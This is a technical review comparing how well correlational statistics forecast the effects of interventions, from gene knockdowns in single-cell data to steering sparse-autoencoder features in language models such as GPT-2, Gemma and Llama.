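A predictor can perform well above chance and still add no new information. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of 1,000 genes are variable and 500 are quiet, and a typical knockdown changes 50 of the variable genes but only five of the quiet ones. Suppose also that variable genes correlate more strongly with all other genes, including the target, but within each group the correlation is unrelated to which genes change. A score that is high for variable genes and low for quiet ones then has an AUROC of 0.72, but it is useless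 to someone who already knows which genes are variable.

Real genes could plausibly behave like this, because sequencing captures few RNA molecules from a weakly expressed gene, and the resulting noise hides both its correlations with other genes and its response to a knockdown. If so, variance's high score partly reflects which changes an experiment can detect, as well as which genes respond.

Correlation with the target helps predict which genes change, but it adds nothing once we know which genes tend to change in general. Kendiukhov looked for a gain in several other ways. Some tests held out measured genes as well as knockdowns, and some replaced logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can use nonlinear relationships. The largest gain was 0.009 on a measure that puts more weight on the top of the ranking, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

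Kendiukhov also compared each changed gene only with unchanged genes of similar average, variance and dropout rate. Attention still scored 0.609 in K562, but adding it to the gene-level features again improved nothing. If the matching had removed every gene-level difference, adding attention should have helped. Perhaps the matching was imperfect and attention reflected the remaining differences.

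The test also uses the correlations only one pair at a time, like the misleading slope of U on A in the linear example. A regression on all genes at once might come closer to the direct effects. Kendiukhov's result is therefore evidence against predicting effects directly from pairwise correlations, but it doesn't show whether a more careful analysis of the same cells could do better.

### What cuts the other way

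In RPE1, the retinal line, attention beat correlation over 1,251 knockdowns, by 0.748 to 0.658 at layer 15. The lead grew when Kendiukhov restricted the test to the 2,000 most variable genes, as in K562. But variance still beat both, and attention added only 0.0001 to the score from gene-level features, so the lead over correlation doesn't show that Geneformer had learned something about regulation that correlation misses. Kendiukhov concludes that attention in RPE1 is a better proxy for those gene-level features.

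The order reversed on data from Adamson and colleagues, where attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. The Adamson experiment was a knockdown screen, but Kendiukhov describes its perturbations as gene activations and treats the reversal as a difference between activating and silencing genes. The reversal is better read as a difference between two datasets from the same cell line.

There was also a sign of pairwise signal for some transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. For 7 of the 18 that Kendiukhov could evaluate, attention weights reliably identified targets listed in TRRUST, a database of regulatory relationships curated from the literature. Matching this database does not establish that attention weights can predict the effects of a knockdown. In RPE1, when Kendiukhov used attention to find the direct targets of 54 transcription factors, the average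 AUROC was 0.559, with wide variation between factors.

Correlation was also linked to known regulation in a way that gene-level statistics did not explain. After Kendiukhov statistically removed the influence of expression levels, correlation in K562 kept about 91% of its above-chance agreement with TRRUST, while attention lost about 76%. Attention in early layers matched databases of proteins that bind to each other, and attention in late layers matched transcriptional regulation, but none of this structure improved the forecasts.

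Kendiukhov attributes the negative result to pretraining, which rewards a model for learning which genes vary together, whatever the cause. He uses the seven transcription factors mainly to defend the result, since they suggest his methods can detect a pairwise signal when there is one. He concedes that he has no decisive positive control, a case where the true causal links are known and the procedure recovers them. Without one, some of the failure could come from the test itself. He also limits the conclusion to attention weights and other individual components, because a model may predict well even if its attention weights poorly reflect how genes affect each other.

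Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer relies on the attention heads that best match known regulation. Removing the top 50 of these heads, out of 324 in the model, left the AUROC at 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He checked that the ablations altered the model's internal state, and infers that the information is spread redundantly across the network. Some of the supporting results are weaker evidence than they seem. Removing all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward computation in layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, the score of layer 13's attention weights. If he also scored the ablated model at layer 13, removing anything from a later layer could not have affected the result.

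### Forecasts from regulatory networks

Biologists have long tried to go beyond pairwise correlation by building a *gene regulatory network*, a map of which genes control which. One can fit each gene's activity as a function of its supposed regulators, then set one gene to a new level and calculate the consequences. Kernfeld and co-authors built a benchmark called PEREGGRN to test such methods. The methods are trained on some perturbations and predict the effects of others, given only which gene is targeted and that gene's resulting level.

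Kernfeld's *Expression forecasting benchmarks*, a running review of such studies begun in 2024, reports that the mean and median of the training data did better than most methods on most datasets and by most measures. Published methods beat these baselines more often on the combination of dataset and measure that their own developers had used. The collection includes experiments that raise the expression of developmental transcription factors in stem cells, so the result isn't confined to knockdowns in cancer lines. Kernfeld says he can't be objective about his own benchmark. Still, the networks failed here even with other perturbations to learn from, and Kendiukhov's correlations had no such data.

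In geneRNIB, another benchmark he reviews, networks built from simple correlations did better than more elaborate ones, including some from pretrained models. This is limited evidence for correlation, because much of the perturbation's effect is already in the input: the test provides the levels of all transcription factors after the perturbation, and only the other genes have to be predicted.

Kernfeld points out that a network can succeed at this for the wrong reason. A certain microRNA, a short RNA that silences other genes, acts on both *FOXA2* and *FAXC*. If the microRNA becomes more active, expression of both genes falls, and a network that wrongly has *FOXA2* controlling *FAXC* will correctly predict the fall in *FAXC* from the fall in *FOXA2*. But the same network would wrongly predict that knocking down *FOXA2* lowers *FAXC*. This is again the difference between seeing and doing,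 so a good score on geneRNIB is weak evidence that a network can predict the effects of new interventions.

Explicitly causal methods have not solved the problem either. The CausalBench paper concludes from large knockdown screens that such methods don't necessarily predict better than ones with no causal theory, or even ones that can't use the interventions in the training data. *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (Kernfeld, 2025) suggests that mechanistic networks fail partly because RNA measurements miss most of the layers of gene regulation. For example, a cell can switch a protein on by modifying it chemically, without changing the amount of its RNA. If an unmeasured protein affects two genes, no regression on their RNA can remove the effect of that common cause.

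### Reading directions from a decoder

A more hopeful claim comes from Bjerregaard, Prada-Luengo and colleagues (2025), in *What do single-cell models already know about perturbations?* They work with generative models such as scVI, which compress each cell's expression profile into a short list of numbers, z, and train a decoder to turn z back into a profile. The training uses no perturbation labels. Bjerregaard and colleagues take the gradient of one gene's predicted activity with respect to z, which is the direction that raises the gene fastest, and move the cell a small step that way:

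z′ = z + η∇g(z)

where g(z) is the decoder's prediction for the gene and η is the step size. A step in the opposite direction imitates a knockdown. When the decoder turns z′ into a profile, other genes have changed as well, which is more realistic than setting a single gene to zero and leaving everything else alone.

They applied this to an existing model of millions of cells, without retraining it, and looked at pancreatic cells from healthy and diabetic mice. In beta cells, raising the insulin gene *Ins1* moved cells from the diabetic region of z towards the healthy one. In alpha cells, raising *Gcg*, the gene for a hormone that increases blood glucose, moved them the other way. They then ranked all genes by how well their gradients aligned with the direction from healthy to diabetic cells. The 200 best-aligned genes were significantly enriched for several biological pathways, many of which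 GPT-5 judged relevant to diabetes. A simpler ranking, by how much each gene's decoded activity differed between the two groups, yielded no significant pathways.

The method also works for properties other than gene activity. With a small extra network that predicts muscle injury from z, the gradients pointed from control cells towards toxin-injured cells. With a network that predicts developmental time, the gradients followed the development of worm embryos.

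To see what kind of forecast this is, take the simplest possible decoder, a linear one. Gene 1's activity is w₁ · z and gene 2's is w₂ · z, each with some noise of its own, and the coordinates of z are uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance of the two genes is then w₁ · w₂. The gradient of gene 1 is w₁, so a step along it changes z by ηw₁ and gene 2 by

η w₂ · w₁ = η Cov(gene 1, gene 2)

Each other gene therefore moves in proportion to its covariance with gene 1, which amounts to using the observational slope. If A and B have variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 and no noise of their own, using the method to raise A by 1 also raises B by 0.8, whether or not A has any influence on B. A real decoder is nonlinear, so the slope varies with the state of the cell. This is an advantage over a single table of correlations, but the slope still describes an association, not a causal effect.

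These gradients differ from the Jacobian of a language model, which comes from the network that someone wants to steer. A decoder only models the data that cells produce, and its derivatives describe how those data vary.

The tests that Bjerregaard and colleagues report are consistent with this. Beta cells in diabetic animals have less insulin activity, so any good summary of the data will put high insulin in the healthy direction. But forcing up *Ins1* in a diabetic cell might not fix its other problems. The line from healthy to diabetic also comes from cells in both conditions, so the model has to find a path between two states in the data, which is easier than predicting a state nobody has measured. Bjerregaard and colleagues call such models "virtual labs", which goes too far without a comparison against measured knockdowns and the usual baselines. The method still looks useful for suggesting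 which genes to investigate.

### The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute's first Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025, gave entrants measured knockdowns of some genes in the cells to be predicted, but the second did not. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes experiments on six cell lines from different tissues, three for a public leaderboard and three for the final ranking. For each line, entrants received profiles of cells whose guide RNAs targeted nothing and a list of genes to knock down, and had to predict the profiles after each knockdown. The final score combined six metrics, because the organisers thought the narrower scoring of 2025 had encouraged teams to optimise the score and neglect the biology.

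There was no official training set, but entrants could use any other data they liked, including their own. The contest was therefore a much less pure test of prediction from undisturbed cells than it first appears. Most of the measurements the teams needed already existed in other cells. Of the 300 target genes, 277 appear in public K562 data and 298 in data from two other lines, HCT116 and HEK293T, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Its headline says that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find the answers.

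A laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina won by a wide margin, with a score of 0.4399. It drew on the company's Billion Cell Atlas, which records responses to CRISPR perturbations in more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Illumina (2026) describes the victory as "powered by" the atlas. The team used statistical methods such as random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between studies, to decide how much weight to give each earlier experiment.

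FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348. They used no pretrained foundation model and no data of their own. They put 222 public datasets of perturbation responses, covering 86 cellular contexts, into a common format and built separate components to predict the direction of each change, its size, and its distribution over individual cells. A team from the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. It combined predictions from its foundation model, X-Cell, which was trained on more than 37 million cells from perturbation screens, with existing knockdown measurements and corrected the result statistically.

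The teams in fourth and fifth place also transferred measured effects from other cells, and the sixth-place team used public perturbation experiments from 32 contexts. The headline has less support in the case of the seventh-place team, from the University of Texas at Austin, which had not fully disclosed its method. DeepTech's only evidence is a team member's social media post about using public data. The scores from second to seventh place differed by only 0.0198, so the order of those teams is little evidence of the merits of their methods.

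A score of 0.44 on a combination of six metrics means little without baseline scores, and DeepTech gives none. A simple baseline could, for instance, average each knockdown's measured effects in other cell lines and add the result to the new line's unperturbed profile. The closest thing to a comparison is a remark by David Burke, a member of Arc's advisory committee on AI, that current models add little information beyond what a real measurement in another cell line would provide.

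Arc's own analysis also indicates that the ten leading models on the validation data made too little use of the undisturbed profiles, which were the entrants' only evidence from the contest about how a new cell line might differ from familiar ones. The models' predicted responses to the same knockdown in different lines had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. Sampling noise could explain some of this gap, because it makes measured responses, and not predictions, look less alike. But the models also did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line that reacts more strongly than the others. A typical knockdown there changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines.

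The models also predicted far too many changes. On the validation lines, real knockdowns typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly. Illumina's winning model predicted a median of about 500, and Xaira's between 122 and 136. As with Kendiukhov's gene-level features, a model can rank the responsive genes fairly well and still predict poorly how many will respond.

Other work on new cell lines includes proper baselines, and the results are better than the contest alone would suggest. The natural baseline assumes that a knockdown has the same effect in the new line as it had on average in other lines. According to Kernfeld, both TxPert and State beat this baseline. State is a model from the Arc Institute with a component pretrained on hundreds of millions of mostly unperturbed cells. Its advantage was smaller for genetic perturbations than for drugs.

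Predicting perturbed cells from unperturbed ones may not require a complex model. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Zelezniak, 2026) introduces BiPert, a linear model that splits each response into a shared part and a part specific to the perturbation. In unseen cell lines, it outperformed existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. An extended version adapts to a new cell line using as few as ten perturbations measured in it, which suggests that a few measurements can provide information that the unperturbed profile lacks.

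Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, present the largest model of this kind so far, trained on more than 564 million cells. CellGemma was trained to predict how each response differs from the average one, so that it could not do well just by reproducing the average. Over 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal in the changes in expression, compared with 33% for the mean baseline and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The team also used it to screen 15,000 compounds by computer for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the compounds it suggested worked, though the effects varied between cell lines. But CellGemma was also fine-tuned on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, so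 its success is not evidence that training on unperturbed cells alone would have been enough.

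## Forecasting side effects from a feature's statistics

The best forecasts for new cell lines relied on measurements of the same knockdown in other cells. Someone who wants to steer a language model can instead use an SAE's weights and a body of text to compute dozens of statistics about a feature before steering it. Two studies from 2026 test whether such statistics can rank features by how they respond to steering. Duan forecasts side effects, while Khan and colleagues forecast how strongly a feature must be steered.

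### Measuring the side effects

Duan used pretrained SAEs for GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two models are tiny by current standards, with about 124 million and 70 million parameters. Duan sampled 300 features per model, excluding those that fire almost never or nearly everywhere, and tested each one on 48-token passages from Wikipedia: some that activate it strongly, some random, and some in which it is weak or silent. For each passage, Duan added the feature's decoder direction at the last token with a coefficient of 1, then measured the change in the logits and the change in SAE features between one and four layers later.

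The stability score is

S = average over contexts i of cos(Δℓᵢ, Δ̄)

where Δℓᵢ is the vector of logit changes in context i, and Δ̄ is the average of these vectors. A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine. The two can differ greatly. If a feature raises certain words in half its contexts and lowers the same words slightly less in the other half, the signed score is 0 and the absolute score is 1. Someone who wants to push the model one way needs a high signed score, but Duan's later test of feature selection uses the absolute one.

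The collateral score is

C / (E + ε)

where C is the average number of frequently active later features that change by more than 0.05, E is the average length of Δℓᵢ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by E does not make the score independent of steering strength. Among GPT-2 features that Duan expected to steer cleanly, doubling the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 more than doubled the score, from 0.76 to 1.71, presumably because many changes were just below the threshold at the lower strength.

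Duan forecasts the side effects of steering with a coefficient of 1, which barely alters what these models would write. In GPT-2, the logit changes had a typical length of about 3.5, or about 0.016 per logit when spread over some 50,000 possible tokens. The average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.007 or less in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The first-order approximation should be accurate at this strength, so a forecast from the Jacobian would have been a demanding comparison, but Duan did not include one.

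### Four families of statistics

| Family | Main statistics | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the cosine between them, decoder crowding | Weights |
| Activation | How often the feature fires; the average, spread and maximum of its activation | Text |
| Co-activation | How many other features fire alongside it, and how evenly | Text |
| Direct-logit footprint | Size and concentration of the feature's direct effect on the logits | Weights |

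*Decoder crowding* is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The direct-logit footprint comes from multiplying the decoder direction by the model's final matrix, ignoring any effect of later layers.

For co-activation, Duan first calculates how often each other feature j fires when feature f does. Dividing these rates by their total gives shares πⱼ, whose entropy is

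H = −(sum over j of πⱼ log πⱼ)

The entropy is low if f usually fires with the same few features and high if it fires with many different ones. It doesn't depend on which features they are, so two features that fire with entirely different sets of features can have the same entropy. Duan's co-activation family has only two such summaries per feature in the first three models and three in Llama.

Duan combined the statistics by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Using five-fold cross-validation, Duan fitted the regression to the measured side effects of 240 features and forecast those of the other 60, repeating this with a different 60 held out each time until every feature had a forecast. Duan measured accuracy by the Spearman correlation between forecasts and measurements, which compares only their rank orders and is 1 when the orders match and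 0 when they are unrelated.

### What the forecasts achieved

The main set of predictors includes everything except a feature's activation strength. Averaged over eight targets, its forecasts had a higher Spearman correlation than forecasts from firing frequency alone, by 0.390 in GPT-2, 0.421 in Pythia, 0.193 in Gemma and 0.451 in Llama. The gains over a baseline that used activation strength were 0.249, 0.299, 0.182 and 0.386, respectively.

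Llama's average is not quite comparable with the others, because Duan used a different set of eight targets there. One of them was the size of the effect on the logits, where the gain was 0.761. That target is easy to predict because decoder directions vary in length in Llama's dictionary, unlike in the other three, so adding a direction "at strength 1" changes the activations more for some features than for others. Decoder length alone correlated with effect size at 0.727. Without that target, Llama's average gain falls to about 0.41, similar to the averages for the two small models.

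The table below gives the scores for signed stability and for the count of disturbed features before division by effect size.

| Predictors | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed stability** | | | | |
| Firing frequency | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.089 | −0.021 |
| Co-activation | 0.033 | 0.156 | 0.127 | not reported |
| Geometry | 0.517 | 0.389 | 0.293 | 0.368 |
| All except activation strength | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.447 |
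| **Disturbed features** | | | | |
| Firing frequency | 0.000 | −0.050 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Co-activation | 0.202 | 0.190 | 0.107 | not reported |
| Geometry | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| All except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |

These correlations are useful for a rough ranking, but which statistics predict well depends on the model. Geometry accounts for nearly all the success in GPT-2, but it is almost useless for predicting how many features are disturbed in Pythia, where the direct-logit footprint alone scores 0.588.

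The strongest single statistic also differs between models. In GPT-2, it was decoder crowding, which correlated with the number of disturbed features at 0.466. In Pythia, the size of the direct-logit footprint correlated most strongly with that number, at 0.391, while crowding correlated most strongly with stability, at −0.360, so more crowded features tended to be less stable. In Gemma, the strongest statistic was the length of the encoder vector, which correlated with signed stability at 0.350. In Llama, footprint size again correlated most strongly with the number of disturbed features, at 0.464, and decoder length correlated most strongly with stability, at 0.366.

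Duan tested whether the statistics only identify features with large effects. He regressed stability on effect size and natural activation strength, then tried to forecast the remaining variation. The score for signed stability did not fall in GPT-2 (0.556), but it fell to 0.490 in Pythia, 0.366 in Llama and 0.237 in Gemma. The cross-validated R² was 0.411 in GPT-2 and −0.171 in Gemma, where the forecasts had a larger squared error than assigning every feature the same average value.

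### Co-activation against geometry

In Duan's results, the co-activation rows come closest to a forecast from observed dependence alone, although the regression still learned its coefficients from steered features. Those rows score between 0.03 and 0.20. Geometry is clearly better in five of the six comparisons; the exception is the count of disturbed features in Pythia.

Controlling for effect size changes the comparison. These are the scores for what remains of signed stability, including a second Llama dictionary with 128,000 features in place of 32,000:

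| Predictors | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama, 32K | Llama, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | −0.006 | 0.274 | 0.018 | 0.207 | 0.279 |
| Geometry | 0.369 | 0.499 | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.105 |

With effect size removed, co-activation outperforms geometry in both Llama dictionaries, probably because much of geometry's success in Llama came from decoder length, which mostly tracks effect size. Co-activation is therefore not redundant everywhere, and it does best relative to geometry in the largest model.

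Co-activation also did well at predicting the effective number of later features that move, which presumably measures how widely the disturbance spreads. Duan's main text hardly discusses this target. Co-activation scored 0.209 in GPT-2 and 0.278 in Pythia, while geometry scored slightly below zero in both. In Gemma, both scored about 0.2. It makes sense that a feature that activates alongside many others would disturb many later features, though the relation is weak.

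These results leave open whether correlations play a larger role. Two or three summary numbers omit nearly everything in a co-activation table, including which features activate together. Duan also didn't run the full set of predictors without the co-activation family, so we can't tell how much that family adds to geometry and the logit footprint. Kendiukhov's test in cells measured exactly this kind of added value, and co-activation contributed almost nothing there.

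### Choosing features that steer cleanly

Duan next tested whether the forecasts help someone choose features. Duan trained a ridge regression to predict a "cleanliness" score, which rises with absolute stability and falls with collateral, and used it to rank unseen features. Duan then compared the top and bottom groups on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features with similar predicted effect sizes. The ranking for GPT-2 used only geometry, while the rankings for the other models used all predictors except activation strength.

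| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (could be chance) |
| Gemma | 0.174 and 0.214 (could be chance) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama | 0.220 and 0.212 (could be chance) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The ranking helped on both measures only in GPT-2, where the collateral result remains significant after a lenient correction for multiple tests but not after a strict one. When Duan doubled the steering strength, the collateral result faded but the stability result persisted. Pythia's stability result is statistically very strong, although the groups differed in effect size (37.6 for the clean group and 32.9 for the messy one). Llama's collateral result is the most convincing among the larger models, because the predicted-clean features disturbed about 26%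 fewer later features per unit of effect and the two groups had almost identical effect sizes.

Comparing the best features with the worst makes any ranking look more useful than it is, because a practitioner without a forecast would pick features at random. Duan included random groups, and the gains over them are smaller. In GPT-2, the stability advantage falls from 0.071 to 0.032, which is still significant, but the collateral advantage could be due to chance. In Gemma, the predicted-clean features had a collateral score of 0.433 and the random ones 0.434, so the small success there came entirely from identifying bad features.

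Forecasting these side effects saves little computation, because measuring them requires no text generation, only one pass over 48 tokens for each feature and context. With 48 contexts per feature, measuring all 16,384 features in the Gemma dictionary would take about 790,000 passes, or 38 million tokens, which is a modest job for one GPU. It would be simpler to steer each feature and measure the result. A forecast would be more useful for pairs of features, or for side effects that appear only in long generated answers, but Duan tested neither.

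### A method that transfers and a predictor that doesn't

Duan distinguishes *method-level transfer* from *mechanism-level transfer*. Method-level transfer means that the same procedure works in a new setting: computing the statistics, fitting a regression on some steered features, and using it to rank the rest. Mechanism-level transfer means that a particular statistic, such as decoder crowding, governs side effects everywhere. Duan concludes that method-level transfer held in all four settings, though unevenly, and that mechanism-level transfer did not.

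This is unsurprising, given how much the dictionaries differ. Average crowding was 0.39 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Pythia, but 0.26 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. A typical Gemma feature was co-active with 459 others, compared with between 35 and 54 in the other three models. A statistic can only separate features if it varies among them in a relevant way, and decoder length doesn't vary at all in three of the four dictionaries. Because the models and the types of SAE changed together, Duan can't say which was responsible.

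The second Llama dictionary avoids that problem because it changes the width of the SAE but keeps the same model. The average gain over firing frequency fell only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.420. But the ranking that had found low-collateral features among 32,000 gave no significant benefit on either measure among 128,000. Ranking by logit footprint alone now picked out more stable features, which it had not done with the smaller dictionary. So even within one model, which predictor is useful depends on how finely the SAE divides the activations into features.

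The claim is only that the method transfers between models, since a regression fitted to GPT-2 was never used to predict effects in Llama. Each new dictionary needs its own set of steered features, and the resulting ranking has to be tested to find out whether it improves stability, reduces collateral effects, or does neither.

### How strong a push a feature needs

Khan and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, use crowding to forecast the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their main statistic, *neighbour density*, resembles Duan's crowding and is computed over the 50 nearest directions. They found a negative correlation, with features in dense neighbourhoods needing smaller coefficients.

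Some features never reached the target at any coefficient tested. The headline figures exclude them, but someone choosing features wouldn't know in advance which ones would fail. The first column below includes them, so it is the fairer test.

| Model and layer | Depth | Correlation, all features | Correlation, responsive features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 16K dictionary | 77% | −0.206 | −0.288 |
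| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 65K dictionary | 77% | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.149 | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | +0.275 | about 0.01 |

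The correlation in the middle of Gemma-2-9B is fairly strong whether or not unresponsive features are included, but in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma it more than halves when the 27 unresponsive features are included. Llama's best figure, −0.266, comes from a related statistic, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour.

These correlations measure only how well a statistic ranks the features. A regression predicting the logarithm of the required coefficient had a cross-validated R² between −0.005 and 0.068 in the four Gemma settings where most features responded, so it did barely better than predicting the average. This is partly because the grid of tested coefficients was coarse. In the first setting in the table, 87 of the 88 responsive features needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Still, density ranked the features of the 65K dictionary better than a small trial did. Its correlation with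 the required coefficient was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1.

Prediction from geometry fails more seriously on Qwen3-8B than the paper suggests. Khan and colleagues say that geometry predicts whether a feature in Qwen can be steered at all, but not how easily. However, the sign is the opposite of the one in Gemma, since the features that never responded in Qwen were the crowded ones. A practitioner who applied the Gemma rule to Qwen would therefore have favoured the wrong features. Khan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way Qwen's SAE was trained, which selects the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. This explanation is incomplete, because Llama's SAE uses a similar method and doesn't show the reversal.

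The forecast was also weaker in deep layers. In layer 36 of the larger Gemma model, 46 of 100 features never reached the target. In layer 24 of the smaller one, the same grid of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force as in layer 22, and the output often degenerated, so the results there reflect the choice of coefficients more than the geometry.

Two design choices further limit the conclusions. The researchers first clamped each candidate feature and discarded any that barely changed the output, so the forecasts rank only features that had already passed a steering test. They also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found. They argue that the true relationship is therefore stronger than the reported one, but that follows only if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding, which they didn't check.

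The paper barely tests co-activation. It computes co-activation from 99 prompts, and in the setting with the strongest geometric result, 59 of the 75 features did not fire on any of them. Among the 16 that did, co-activation had no detectable relation to the required coefficient. In Llama, it had a weak relation in the same direction as geometry (−0.124 and −0.134). The paper's conclusion that co-activation contributes little is fair for a sample that small, but a proper corpus could give a different result.

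### Why crowding might matter

If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding ten units of one also adds three units along the other. Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded features are easier to steer because steering one also adds to the activation along its neighbours' directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as those of the other features. But the researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected for their relevance to refusal, so a feature surrounded by those features was bound to have neighbours aligned with it. A crowded feature whose neighbours are unrelated to the intended behaviour might be no easier to steer.

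Neighbours that help produce the intended behaviour may also cause side effects. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that steering with a feature that overlapped with a target feature, but was unrelated to it in meaning, raised the probability of the target's typical tokens, and that more overlap produced a larger shift. These interventions worked much less well in GPT-2-small than in Pythia-70M. This difference is hard to explain simply, because crowding was Duan's best predictor of disturbance in GPT-2 and a poor one in Pythia.

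In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) varied the amount of overlap themselves. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a penalty on the overlap between decoder directions, adapted the model to work through the SAE, and then swapped features that represent first names while the model solved arithmetic problems. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman's letters but still got the right number of pages. They report that interventions became more isolated as the penalty increased, with no loss of accuracy on a standard set of maths problems.

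This is causal evidence that overlap contributes to interference, though the retraining changed the model as well as the dictionary. Their theory gives less support to crowding as a way of ranking features. They prove an upper limit on the distortion from a push of size δ along feature j, and the part that depends on the push grows with

δ² × (sum over other features k of (dⱼ · dₖ)²)

The sum runs over the whole dictionary, and 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would add about 28 to it. Fifty neighbours at a cosine of 0.2 add only 2, so by this measure a crowded feature is only slightly worse than an isolated one. The limit also counts every feature equally, whether or not the later layers use it.

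Discarding crowded features could have a drawback. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) use "stability" differently, to mean whether a feature reappears when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start. Crowding was the best single predictor of this, with an AUROC of 0.816 in Pythia-70M, and crowded features were more likely to reappear. They did not test steering. But if the same holds in other dictionaries, selecting isolated features for their clean effects would also favour the features most likely to be artefacts of a particular training run.

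Crowded features may therefore be easier to steer with, cause more disturbance, and be more reproducible. Nobody has measured all three properties on the same features. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, and Duan did not look for the coefficient needed to achieve a goal. Measuring side effects and the required coefficient together matters because a feature that causes twice as much disturbance per unit of push may be the better choice if it needs only a third of the push.

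### Forecasting which behaviours change

Both studies predict one number per feature, so their methods can't predict, for example, that making a model more thorough will also make it disclose more uncertainty. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, come closer to predicting such effects in two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered whole behaviours with difference-of-averages vectors, like those used in contrastive activation addition. For each of about 50 behaviours that they could reliably steer, they measured the effect on 67 behaviours, using another language model to score the answers. They generated about 128,000 answers per steered model.

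Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variance, and it can't do much better because it is symmetric. It gives the same forecast for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A, but the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Plain correlation between two behaviours is also symmetric, so it has the same limitation.

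Their own forecast makes fuller use of observed data. Using runs without steering, they learn a map from activations at the layer to be steered to activations a few layers later, and train linear probes to detect each behaviour at the later layer. To forecast a side effect, they pass the steering direction through the map and apply the probe to the result. This resembles regressing downstream activations on upstream ones in the linear case, which separates a direction's own effect from the effects of features that are usually active with it. For the side effects it flagged as important, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 68–78% of cases, substantially more often than simple baselines.

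The size of a side effect, by contrast, depended mainly on which behaviour Ong and colleagues measured, whichever one they steered, much as some genes respond to almost any knockdown. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table of effects. In answers written without steering, the main pattern among the same 67 scores accounted for only 9–10%. Some of that gap arises because scores for individual answers are noisier than averaged effects. Even so, how these behaviours vary together in ordinary answers gives little indication of how strongly steering makes them move together.

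## Correlation and downstream connections as guides to which feature will steer

Regressions on a feature's statistics are a recent idea. Researchers more often choose a feature to steer by looking at the text that activates it. If the feature is most active on mentions of apples, they add its direction and expect the model to write about apples. They are predicting the effect of an intervention from a correlation between a feature and a topic, and the prediction is often wrong.

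### Detecting an input and changing the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain many of these failures by distinguishing *input features*, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular tokens. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens it promotes most directly, which they find by applying the model's final matrix to its decoder direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list:

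S_in = (top activating tokens on the list) / (all top activating tokens)

This score needs only text and weights, but the *output score* needs a steered run. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," amplify the feature strongly, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

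S_out = P with steering − P without steering

An output score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce a listed token next.

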